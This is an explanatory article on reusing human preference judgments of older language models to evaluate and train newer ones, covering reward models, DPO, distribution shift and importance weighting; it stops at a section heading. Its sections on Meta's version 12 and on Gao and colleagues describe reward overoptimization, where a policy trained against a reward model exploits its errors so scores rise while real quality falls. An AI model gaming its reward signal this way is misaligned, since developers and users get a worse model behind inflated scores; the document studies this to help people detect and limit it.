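# Evaluating and training new language models on human feedback about older ones

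## What it means to reuse feedback on an older model

Companies that build language models pay people to judge the models' responses. They use the judgments to measure how good a model is and to train a better one. Each judgment is about a response from one version of the model, and a few months later the company has a newer version whose responses nobody has judged. Reusing feedback means using the old judgments to evaluate or train the new version, so that the company needs fewer new judgments, or none.

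Suppose a company collected 10,000 judgments on version 1 of its assistant. For each one, a person read two of version 1's responses to the same request and recorded which was better. Version 3 is now ready for testing, and the company wants to know how people would rate it, and to improve it further before release, without paying for another 10,000 judgments. In *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024) ask the more general question of whether human feedback on one language model's responses can be used to evaluate another model.

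Feedback often comes from an older model than the one being trained or evaluated. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen successive versions of a Meta model for social chat, with the preferences of trained annotators as the main training signal. This can also happen within a single project. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that most of the comparisons for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, were of outputs from preliminary models that had learned only from written examples.

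### Policies and probabilities

The prompt is the text a model receives, including any earlier turns of the conversation, and the response is the text it returns. A policy is a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. A language model is a policy because it assigns a probability to every possible response and normally draws one at random. Version 1 is the old policy, which the statistical literature calls the logging or behaviour policy. Version 3 is the new policy, also known as the target policy. The probability of a response y to a prompt x is π₀(y | x) under the old policy and π(y | x) under the new one.

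Models generate text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. The probability of each token depends on the prompt and on the tokens before it, so the probability of a whole response of n tokens is a product:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 give a response a probability of 0.18, and two hundred tokens at 0.8 each give about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. The probabilities are this small because there are so many possible responses. Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, count 30,000¹⁰⁰ possible outputs for a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and a length of 100. Version 3 will therefore almost never repeat a long response of version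 1 word for word. The company can still calculate the probability that version 3 gives to that response by running the stored text through version 3 and multiplying the token probabilities.

The usual measure of how far the new policy has moved from the old one is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler):

KL(π ‖ π₀) = average of log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] over responses y drawn from π

The divergence is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms, and it is zero when the two policies are identical. At 5 nats, a response sampled from the new policy is, on geometric average, about 150 times as probable under the new policy as under the old one. Computing the divergence uses no human judgment, so it doesn't measure whether the new responses are better.

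### From preferences to scores

A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt, with a record of which one the judge preferred. To turn such records into a measure of quality, developers mostly rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response has a score r, and that the difference between two scores fixes the chance of each outcome:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

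The function σ is the sigmoid. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A response that leads by one point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by two points has an 88% chance. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every response to a prompt changes no prediction. Preference pairs alone therefore cannot show whether both responses were good or both were poor, and reporting an absolute score requires choosing a reference point. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that responses written by their labelers averaged zero. Bhargava and colleagues avoid needing a reference point by defining the value of a policy as the probability that the response it ranks first is also the one people prefer.

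A reward model is a model trained on judgments to give any response a score. It is often a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Training minimises the average, over all preference pairs, of

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss for a pair is 0.13 if the model scores the chosen response two points above the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores the chosen response two points below. In the company's case, the average covers only version 1's responses, so errors on text that version 1 hardly ever produces barely affect the loss, however often version 3 produces such text.

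Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these scores for training. The developer first fine-tunes a model on example responses, then collects preference pairs on its output and fits a reward model to them. A reinforcement learning algorithm then samples new responses from the model being trained, called the policy, and scores them with the reward model. It adjusts the policy to raise the average score, minus a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the starting policy. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023), the penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

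The method that gives their paper its title, DPO for short, needs no separate reward model. The policy that maximises the RLHF objective satisfies r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt, where π_ref is the starting policy, or reference policy. Bradley–Terry uses only differences between scores, so the prompt term cancels and leaves a loss in terms of the policy itself:

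loss = −log σ(β log [π(chosen | x) / π_ref(chosen | x)] − β log [π(rejected | x) / π_ref(rejected | x)])

Each training step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, most strongly for pairs that the model being trained currently ranks wrongly. The algorithm doesn't sample from that model during training, so it can run entirely on stored pairs.

### What can change after the judgments

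By the time version 3 arrives, the policy has changed. The prompts may have changed as well, because users want other things, and so may the judges or the standards they apply. The arithmetic of importance weights shows why it matters to keep these apart. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the probability of a record in the old dataset as

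P(x) · π₀(a | x) · π₀(b | x) · P(a preferred to b | x)

that is, the chance of the prompt, of each of the two responses, and of the judge's choice. For version 3 the expression is the same with π in place of π₀. Dividing the new expression by the old gives the importance weight of the pair, π(a | x) π(b | x) / [π₀(a | x) π₀(b | x)]. The prompt term and the judge's term have dropped out, but only because the derivation takes both to be the same as before. If users or judges have changed, the true ratio has two more factors, and the token probabilities of the two models contain no information about either. Weights built from the two policies correct for the change of policy and for nothing else.

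The prompts people send can change within months. Anthropic (2026) found that coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations on Claude.ai between November 2025 and February 2026, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. It attributes part of this to school holidays and part to an influx of casual users. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found that messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of usage, in data through July 2025.

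A developer can correct some of this by weighting old judgments to match the mix of recent prompts, which are easy to record. With Anthropic's figures, each old judgment on a personal request would count 42/35 = 1.2 times, and each one on coursework would count 12/19 ≈ 0.63 times. The weighting corrects only for differences between categories that the developer thought to distinguish, and it cannot supply judgments on kinds of request that nobody made of version 1.

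Changing the model can change the prompts it receives. When work on InstructGPT began, Ouyang and colleagues had to ask their labelers to write instructions, because users of the earlier GPT-3 models seldom sent any. The effect is stronger in long conversations, because the prompt includes the model's own earlier turns. A stored conversation with version 1 might have gone differently with version 3. Nie and colleagues, who trained on fixed conversation histories, acknowledge this weakness and limit it by taking the histories from recent traffic.

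Feedback is harder to correct when the labeling standard has changed. The labelers who produced InstructGPT's training data prioritized helpfulness over truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, Ouyang's team told labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. A helpful but false answer that won under the earlier instructions could well lose under the later ones, and reweighting responses can't turn the old label into the new one. Nie's team likewise revised its annotation questions as the product gained features such as image generation and as new faults appeared.

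Changing the labelers but keeping the instructions seems to do less damage. In a test on InstructGPT data, reward models predicted the choices of labelers in their training data 72.4% of the time and those of other labelers 69.6% of the time.

Individual judges also change their answers. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the cases over three to five sessions. On average, people changed their answer to the same case 6–20% of the time, and more often when the case was hard. These percentages do not carry over to comparisons of chatbot answers, because allocating kidneys is a very different task. However, the design does isolate changes in the judge, because only the order of presentation differed when a case was repeated.

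Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, analyzed two datasets of human feedback on language models. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. They think people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, and that the problem lies mainly in ambiguous or value-laden judgments. If so, the company should worry more about old pairs where the choice depended on tone or politics than about pairs where one answer was plainly wrong. Purely random inconsistency averages out over many judgments, but a shift in what judges value does not, so collecting more judgments under the old standard only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong answer.

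### Ways of reusing the data

One option for the company with 10,000 pairs is to keep version 1's responses and their judgments and reweight them. Each judgment counts more if version 3 is more likely than version 1 to produce those responses, and less if it is less likely. Version 3 doesn't have to generate anything, but the company needs the probabilities of the responses under both versions, so it must have kept version 1 or stored its probabilities. Version 1 must also have chosen its responses with some randomness. Kreutzer and colleagues point out that systems in production often show users only the most likely output, which leaves the weights without a sound basis. The company can use the same weights to evaluate version 3 or to retrain a reward model.

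Alternatively, the company can train a reward model on the old pairs and use it to score version 3's responses to a set of prompts. Statisticians call this the direct method when it is used to estimate how good version 3 is. As Bhargava and colleagues note, it requires only samples from version 3 and no probabilities. Its weakness is that a biased reward model biases the estimate. RLHF uses the same scores to train version 3.

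DPO trains the new model directly on the old preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The new model learns to favour the responses that people preferred among the older model's. Rafailov and colleagues expected this use, noting that practitioners would like to reuse public preference datasets instead of collecting their own. The reference policy should then be the model that produced the responses. When that model is unavailable, they approximate it by fine-tuning a model on the preferred responses.

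Some feedback comes as a score for a single response, such as a user's rating of a translation from one to five. Developers store the prompt, response and score together, and later use these records to train the new policy with reinforcement learning. Kreutzer and colleagues do not update the live system immediately because some user feedback is hostile or unrepresentative and could make the system worse.

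Real projects combine these methods. For its social chat models, Meta trained a reward model on preference pairs and used it to score fresh responses for reinforcement learning. It also used DPO on a small set of stored pairs, some of them inherited from Llama 3.1, to patch urgent safety and style problems.

Importance weighting gives the correct value on average if the old policy could have produced everything the new one produces, but any single estimate may be too far off to be useful because a few judgments receive most of the weight. A reward model's estimates vary less, but they may be consistently wrong. Only experiments can show how much either fault matters, and it is worth checking who supplied the labels, because some researchers save the expense of human judges by using a large "gold" reward model instead, a set-up that Ackermann and colleagues describe.

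### Cheap responses and expensive judgments

Much of the theory behind these methods was developed for fields like medicine and advertising, where trying out a new policy is the hard part. A hospital considering a new rule for prescribing a drug knows from its records how each past patient fared on the treatment they received, but not how they would have fared on the alternative. Testing the rule on new patients exposes them to the risk the hospital is trying to assess.

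Landesberg and Narayan (2025) point out in *Causal Judge Evaluation* that language models are different because generating text is cheap and grading it is expensive. The company can easily generate version 3's responses to all 10,000 prompts, and lacks only people's opinions of them. Landesberg and Narayan distinguish evaluation from the old records alone, evaluation of fresh responses with a learned score, and a combination of the two. The learned score is based on judgments of the old policy's responses, so the main risk with fresh responses is that the score misjudges them. A developer can test for this by having people judge a small sample.

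The advantage shrinks when the feedback consists of what users do. Nie and colleagues recorded whether users continued a conversation within ten minutes of a response. Nobody can observe that for a new model without putting it in front of users, much as with a new advertisement, so they ran week-long trials, typically with a tenth of the traffic on the new model and a tenth on the old.

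## How fast a reward model loses accuracy as the model changes

A reward model's accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which it gives the higher score to the response that people preferred. Random guessing gives 50%. The company with 10,000 old pairs can easily measure accuracy on version 1's responses by keeping some pairs out of training. But it needs to know the accuracy on version 3's responses, which may be much lower.

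### Why accuracy falls

Suppose people's preferences between any two responses stay the same, and users keep sending the same prompts. Then versions 1 and 3 differ only in how often they produce each response. Statisticians call this covariate shift, which means that the distribution of inputs changes while the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. Hidetoshi Shimodaira analyzed the problem in 2000, and Ackermann and colleagues apply his analysis to reward models.

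Let L_old(θ) be the average loss of a reward model with parameters θ on pairs from the old policy, and L_new(θ) its average loss on pairs from the new one. With unlimited old data, training finds the parameters θ° that minimise L_old. For scoring the new policy's responses, the company wants the parameters θ* that minimise L_new. By definition,

L_new(θ°) ≥ L_new(θ*)

The two sides are equal if the reward model is correctly specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters reproduces people's preferences exactly. That setting minimises the loss under both policies, so with unlimited data and adequate coverage the company would not need to reweight anything. Ackermann and colleagues assume that real reward models are misspecified. A misspecified model has to make errors, and they fall mostly on responses that version 1 rarely produced.

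A simplified example shows why more judgments of an older version's answers do not help. Suppose people prefer longer answers up to 300 words and shorter ones beyond that, but the reward model can only add or subtract a fixed amount per word. Version 1 writes answers of 100 to 300 words, so the best-fitting reward model adds points for each word and ranks all of these answers correctly. If version 3 writes answers of 350 to 600 words, the same reward model ranks every pair of them in the wrong order, and training it on another million judgments of version 1's answers would not change this.

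A more flexible reward model could represent the turn at 300 words, but it would still need judgments of longer answers to learn where it comes. With only a handful of such answers in the old data, its scores for them would be little better than guesses. If the judges have changed, the shift is no longer a covariate shift, and a more flexible model does not help.

Ackermann and colleagues illustrate the effect of misspecification with a simple experiment. The "responses" are points in a square, the true reward has many peaks, and the reward model is a neural network with a single hidden layer of four units. The reward model ranked pairs from the starting policy well, but its accuracy dropped quickly once the policy changed. The true reward rose at first and then fell. Only the policy had changed, so that change must have caused the loss of accuracy. The network was deliberately tiny, so the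 experiment doesn't show how quickly reward models for language models lose accuracy.

### Meta's reward models, batch by batch

CharacterFlywheel reports figures based on human judgments in a working product, the AI characters that users of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger create and chat with. Nie and colleagues collected conversations from public traffic and internal testers, and annotators compared pairs of responses by how engaging they were. In "static" annotation, the annotators judged responses to an existing conversation. In "interactive" annotation, they chatted with the character themselves and judged its responses turn by turn.

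The team built its reward models on Llama 3.1 70B and retrained them on all the data so far as each batch of judgments arrived. It then measured each reward model's accuracy on each batch. The table gives static accuracy first and interactive accuracy second, in percent.

| Reward model, by latest training batch | 23 Sept 2024 batch | 18 Oct batch | 18 Nov batch | 29 Dec batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
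| September | 72.5 / 60.8 | 57.2 / 50.3 | 55.8 / 50.0 | 57.5 / 51.3 |
| October | 71.5 / 63.4 | 72.1 / 64.4 | 55.7 / 51.0 | 55.5 / 52.1 |
| November | 73.2 / 64.5 | 74.3 / 62.4 | 72.5 / 62.8 | 61.9 / 54.6 |
| December | 74.2 / 64.4 | 73.5 / 63.1 | 75.4 / 64.8 | 74.2 / 66.9 |

On static pairs, the September model lost 15 points of accuracy on the next batch, dated 25 days later. On interactive pairs, it did no better than guessing. It did about as well on the December batch, more than three months after its own, as on the October one. Scores were good only when the model had trained on the batch being tested. These figures don't support the idea that a reward model loses accuracy gradually.

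Retraining brought accuracy on the static pairs in each new batch back above 72%. Accuracy on earlier batches did not noticeably fall, but it improved little, so Nie and colleagues infer that each batch captures fairly distinct preferences. Training on more varied data may help, though the evidence is slight. The November model, trained on three batches, scored 61.9% on the December pairs before it was trained on any of them, while the September and October models scored 57.5% and 55.5%.

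The table does not isolate the effect of the policy, because while Meta was releasing new versions, it was also drawing conversations from more recent traffic and revising some of the annotation questions. Annotators compared responses from a pool of models or from prompts written to improve a response, so a batch does not correspond to one policy. The choice of prompts alone can affect the results. When the team trained the same starting model on prompts from the latest version's traffic instead of earlier versions' traffic, engagement depth was 10.6% higher in a test with users.

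It is also unclear how much accuracy the models lost. Where Nie and colleagues discuss the table, they do not say whether they kept some pairs from each batch out of training. If they didn't, the high scores partly reflect memorised pairs. Another of their experiments suggests this is a real possibility. Three annotators judged each pair, and the team split the pairs into training and evaluation sets. When the evaluation label came from one randomly chosen annotator, the newly trained pointwise reward models scored only 59–60%, about the same as a baseline without the new training. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, the new models scored about 71% and the baseline 67%.

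If a reward model is 60% accurate on unseen pairs with a single noisy label, then 57% on the next month's batch is a small loss. The two figures come from different pairs, so the comparison is only suggestive. A company that repeats Meta's exercise should hold out part of every batch and have several people judge each pair it uses for evaluation.

### Version 12

The reward model's errors also affected one of Meta's releases. Before deploying a version, the team calculated its win rate, the share of prompts on which a reward model scored the new version's response above the previous version's. Successful versions usually had win rates of 50–65%.

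Version 12 reached 70.7% according to the reward signal for user traffic, but only 43.7% according to the one for internal traffic. In the week-long test with users, engagement depth (the amount of use among people who used the product at all) fell by 2.9%, whereas the previous version had raised it by 18.2%. Engagement breadth (how regularly people used the product) rose by just 0.05%.

Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the model into a region where the reward model was unreliable. They now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning, along with any large disagreement between the two signals. One round of training seldom produces a very large improvement, so a very high win rate more likely reflects errors in the reward model. Versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit and engagement rose again, with version 14 gaining 8.8% in breadth and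 11.2% in depth. However, the limit is based on one failure among eight deployed versions, and another product might need a different one.

Some faults in a new version have causes other than the reward model. Version 12 used emojis heavily, and the team later reduced them by changing the annotation guidelines and the mix of data. In a separate experiment, the team removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, but the average emoji count still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The model was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation.

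### Training against a fixed reward model

Version 12 is an example of overoptimization, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls. This is worse than ordinary covariate shift because training moves the new policy towards responses the reward model scores highly, including those it overrates. A version 3 trained against the old reward model is therefore harder for that reward model to score accurately than one trained in some other way.

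The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those pairs. They improved a policy against each small model and recorded the gold model's score. They did this with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one the small model scores highest.

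With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: R = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R = d (α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β depend on factors such as the size of the reward model and its training set. Under the best-of-n formula, quality peaks at d = α / 2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Under the reinforcement learning formula, quality returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak, so the decline is slower. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted results up to about 10 nats.

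Random errors in the reward model would not produce this decline if they were independent of true quality and normally distributed. If the score is true quality plus noise of this kind, and quality is also normally distributed with the same variance as the noise, each extra point of score brings half a point of true quality on average. Quality then rises more slowly than the score, but on average it doesn't fall. Because the gold score did fall, Gao and colleagues infer that either the noise breaks these assumptions or something other than noise contributes to the decline. One possible explanation is that the reward model's errors get worse in regions with few training pairs.

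Training reward models on more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, but models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. Policy size mattered less than one might expect, since policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same divergence.

Developers responded to the problem by collecting new preferences on each new policy. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) traces the practice to Yuntao Bai and colleagues, who in 2022 wanted to make reward models more robust and better calibrated. Bai's team attributed the weakness to a lack of data on high-scoring responses, the kind a better policy produces.

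Wolf and colleagues tested the practice over four rounds with a small language model and a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. Each round added preferences on 1,000 instructions. With the first round's reward model, the gold score turned negative once the policy had diverged by more than about 200 nats, but by the fourth round it stayed positive even at high divergence. It also stayed positive when the team trained the reward model on the latest round alone, which had no more data than the first, so the improvement did not depend on a larger dataset. Most of the gain came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

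Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a policy can usefully move with a given number of comparisons. In their model, the greatest possible improvement is roughly

gain = σ √(2 · min{K, log(pM)})

where K is the KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, σ the standard deviation of quality among responses, and p the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Improvement grows with the square root of the divergence until K reaches log(pM), and moving further brings nothing more. If p is 1, the company's 10,000 comparisons support a move of about 9.2 nats, and 100,000 would support 11.5. Ten times as many judgments would thus raise the attainable improvement by only 12%.

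The formula explained 97–99% of the variation in their experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons, all of responses from one fixed policy, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. The theory assumes that the quality of each response is drawn independently, so a judgment on one response carries no information about similar ones. Real reward models generalise between similar responses, so the company should not treat 9.2 nats as a safe limit.

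Limits on KL divergence also do not transfer between training methods. Wolf's first-round policy was based on about 1,000 comparisons, for which the formula gives a limit of at most 6.9 nats, but its gold score did not turn negative until about 200 nats. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning increases KL divergence much more than best-of-n sampling does for the same improvement. Many changes to a policy add to the divergence without affecting quality.

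### Changing only the responses

To measure how much old responses alone reduce a reward model's accuracy, an experiment has to keep the prompts and the judge the same and vary only the model that wrote the responses. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) come close to this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*. They trained five reward models on the same prompts, using labels from another reward model. The five differed in the share of prompts whose response pairs came from the policy itself, a small open language model called Pythia-2.8B. The remaining pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of other models' responses.

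| Share of prompts with the policy's own responses | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% |

The reward model trained entirely on other models' responses scored 76.2% on responses of that kind and 58.7% on the policy's own. Part of this 17.5-point drop arose because the policy's responses were harder to rank. Even the reward model trained only on them scored just 66.0%. A fairer estimate of the effect of changing models is about 7 points, the difference between 66.0% and 58.7%. Training on the policy's own responses for half the prompts recovered 5 of those points and barely reduced accuracy on the UltraFeedback pairs.

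Seven points is roughly half the drop between batches in Meta's static data, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Razin's labels came from a reward model, which is more consistent than people. UltraFeedback's responses also come from unrelated models, whereas version 3 of an assistant may write much like version 1.

Besides being less accurate, the reward model trained on UltraFeedback gave the policy's own responses scores with half the variance of those from the model trained on the policy's responses. Razin and colleagues prove that training is slow when a reward model gives similar scores to all the responses a policy is likely to produce, however accurately it ranks them. The best reward model for one policy may therefore be a poor choice for the next. In their experiments, reward models that were accurate on UltraFeedback but not on the policy's responses trained the policy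 badly and tended to cause overoptimization.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) used 17 reward models to train the same starting policy, an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy had different base models or were trained on different prompts. Even some of the reward models that scored highest on the paper's public benchmark often brought no improvement. A company that switches to a new base model between versions risks the same mismatch if it keeps its old reward model.

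A model trained with DPO can also serve as a reward model, so DPO has a similar problem. According to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), these implicit reward models generalize less well than ordinary ones to responses from another model, losing up to 7% in accuracy.

A reward can also stay reliable while the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, for 100 steps, using a judge's estimate of the probability that an answer was correct as the reward. It then compared the rewards for all 25,600 sampled answers with an answer key. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true share of correct answers throughout, so the policy did not learn to inflate it. The average gap between estimated and actual probabilities was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a more conventional judge built on the same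 model. But 100 steps is a short run, and human preferences have no answer key, so a company would have to pay people to check whether its reward model was still accurate.

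## Reweighting old judgments, and why the weights become extreme

A company that doubts its reward model's scores for version 3 can instead reweight the judgments of version 1's responses. Statisticians call this method importance sampling, or inverse propensity scoring (IPS), where the propensity is the old policy's probability of the response it gave. The estimate is right on average, but as responses get longer or the two versions differ more, it quickly becomes too noisy to use.

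### The estimator

Take the simplest kind of feedback first, where a person approves or rejects a single response. Let r(x, y) be the probability that a judge approves response y to prompt x. The value of the new policy is the average approval of its own responses, which for one prompt is

V(π) = Σ π(y | x) r(x, y), summed over all responses y

The company has n records from the old policy. Each contains a prompt xᵢ, a response yᵢ and a judgment rᵢ, which is 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. With the importance weight w(x, y) = π(y | x) / π₀(y | x), the estimate is

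V̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ, yᵢ) rᵢ

The proof that this is right on average takes two lines. The old policy produces y with probability π₀(y | x), so the expected value of one term is

E[w r] = Σ π₀(y | x) · [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] · r(x, y)

= Σ π(y | x) r(x, y) = V(π)

The old policy's probabilities cancel, and averaging over many records and prompts doesn't change this, so the estimator is unbiased. Bhargava and colleagues prove the same result for ranked lists of responses. The proof doesn't depend on a model of what people like, so a biased reward model can't distort the estimate. It does assume that the prompts and the judges' standards have stayed the same, that the old policy could have produced the response, and that the company knows the exact probability.

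### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses.

| Response | Old probability | New probability | Approval rate | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.29 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.9 | 10 |

People approve 47.5% of the old policy's responses (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.9) and would approve 71% of the new policy's. The unweighted average of the old judgments would therefore underestimate the new policy's approval rate. Weighting corrects this by giving each judgment of C a weight of 10 and each judgment of A a weight of less than a third.

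The correction makes the estimate depend heavily on how often C appears. With 20 logged responses, C is missing 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), and the estimate then averages 0.27. C appears exactly once 38% of the time, and the estimate then averages 0.71, the correct value. The other 26% of the time, C appears at least twice and the estimate averages 1.15 or more, although an approval rate can't exceed 1. The estimate averages 0.71 over many datasets, but the company has only one dataset.

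The effective sample size puts a number on the loss. It is roughly n divided by the average squared weight, and here the average squared weight is

0.7 × 0.29² + 0.25 × 1.2² + 0.05 × 10² ≈ 5.4

By a rule of thumb that uses only the weights, the 10,000 old judgments therefore count for about as much as 1,850 judgments of the new policy's own responses. The estimator above does worse in this example because C, the response with the largest weight, is also the one people usually approve, so the estimate rises whenever C happens to be overrepresented in the sample. With 10,000 old judgments, its standard error is 0.021, which is what about 490 judgments of the new policy's own responses would give. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n would remove much of this error.

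### A preference pair needs two weights

The company's 10,000 records are preference pairs, and version 1 wrote both responses in each, so the weight of a pair is the product of the two single weights:

w(a, b) = w(x, a) · w(x, b)

In the example, pairing B with C gives a weight of 12, and pairing A with B gives 0.34. The average squared weight is also a product, 5.4 × 5.4 ≈ 29, so the effective fraction falls from 18% to 3.4%.

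The product formula assumes that the two responses are independent draws. Bhargava and colleagues assume instead that a list never contains the same response twice, so the second response comes from those that remain. Under this assumption, the weight for B followed by C is 12.9. The difference doesn't matter for long responses, because two independent draws are almost never the same.

A common question is how often people would prefer version 3 to version 1, and answering it takes only one weight. One response in each old pair can stand for version 1, so only the other response, a, has to be reweighted to represent version 3. The average of w(x, a) over all records, with records in which a lost counted as zero, is an unbiased estimate of that win rate. Estimating what people would say about two responses from version 3, or retraining a reward model for such pairs, takes both weights.

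Bhargava and colleagues tried the estimator on 500 prompts from Nectar, a public dataset with seven responses to each prompt and rankings by GPT-4. They took the old policy's probabilities from Phi3 and the new policies' probabilities from mixtures of Phi3 and Llama3, both small language models. Plain IPS had the largest error of all their estimators at every list length. The test was easy in one respect, because both policies could choose only among the seven stored responses.

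### Responses the old policy could have produced

Statisticians call the first condition common support. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) defines it as the requirement that π₀(y | x) = 0 implies π(y | x) = 0. If the old policy never produces a response, no amount of old data will contain a judgment of it to reweight.

Ackermann and colleagues conclude that every language model whose last step is a softmax meets this condition, and mathematically they are right. A softmax turns the model's raw score for each possible next token into a probability, which is never exactly zero. Meeting the condition guarantees that the estimate converges if the company collects enough judgments, but not that 10,000 are enough.

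Suppose half of version 3's responses to some request are of a type that version 1 produced once in 100,000 responses. In *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) use (1 − q)ⁿ for the chance that n samples miss a region of probability q. Here, there is about a 90% chance that the 10,000 old judgments include no response of this type, in which case the estimate leaves out half of what version 3 does. When such a response does appear, its weight is 50,000. If the judge approved it, it adds 50,000/10,000 = 5 to an estimate that should lie between 0 and 1.

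Longer responses make this worse. Landesberg and Narayan show that the old policy's chance of producing text typical of a different policy shrinks exponentially with the number of tokens. Even perfectly accurate probabilities would not help, because the relevant responses are not in the data.

### Knowing the exact probability

The denominator of the weight has to be the probability with which version 1 generated the response under the settings used at the time. Recomputing that probability later by running the stored text through version 1 often gives a different number.

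Temperature is one such setting. Before sampling, the software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature, so a value below 1 makes likely tokens more likely. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20 at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.7 raises the first probability to 0.88. If a response consists of 200 such choices and the model took the more likely token each time, a company that forgets to account for the temperature underestimates the response's old probability by a factor of about 140 million.

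Many systems also truncate. Top-p sampling, for example, keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of perhaps 95%, and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. Ignoring the rescaling can produce an error of up to 5% per token, which compounds to a factor of as much as 5 million over 300 tokens. Truncation also breaks common support, because the discarded tokens have a probability of exactly zero, so version 1 could not have written a response in which version 3 uses one of them.

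The system prompt, the instructions that the developer places before the user's message, is part of the input and affects every token. A company that has since edited it, or that inserted the date or details about the user, needs the original text for each record. Even a short addition can change the probabilities substantially. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) compared one model's probabilities for the same answers with and without a round of feedback in the prompt, on AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems. The log of the ratio between the two probabilities averaged 0.129 per token and 142 per response. The paper describes weighting whole responses as infeasible.

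A company can't recover the old probability if it deleted version 1 without recording that probability. A company that collected judgments on another provider's model may also be unable to get it. Landesberg and Narayan report that, at the time of the study, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not offer a way to compute the probability of a given text under their chat models.

Even with the right model, prompt and settings, recomputed probabilities may not match the original ones. Identical model weights give different probabilities at different numerical precisions and in different inference software, according to *Rollout Correction* (Li, 2025), the documentation for part of the open-source training library verl. Many training systems generate responses with one program and compute probabilities with another, then treat the second program's probabilities as the first's. Li warns that this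 mistake can make training collapse. It is safer to record each token's probability as the model generates it, after temperature and truncation.

Landesberg and Narayan measured how large these discrepancies can be. They ran Llama 3.3 70B twice on 4,961 prompts, changing only the random seed and keeping the same system prompt. Because the policy had not changed, every weight should have been 1 and the effective sample size 100%, but the effective sample size was 26%. They attribute this to variation in the provider's service, rounding errors and possibly mismatches in how the software split the text into tokens. If the errors in the log weights were normally distributed, an effective sample size of 26% corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.2 nats per response. An error of that size multiplies or divides a weight by more than three.

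### How the weights grow with length

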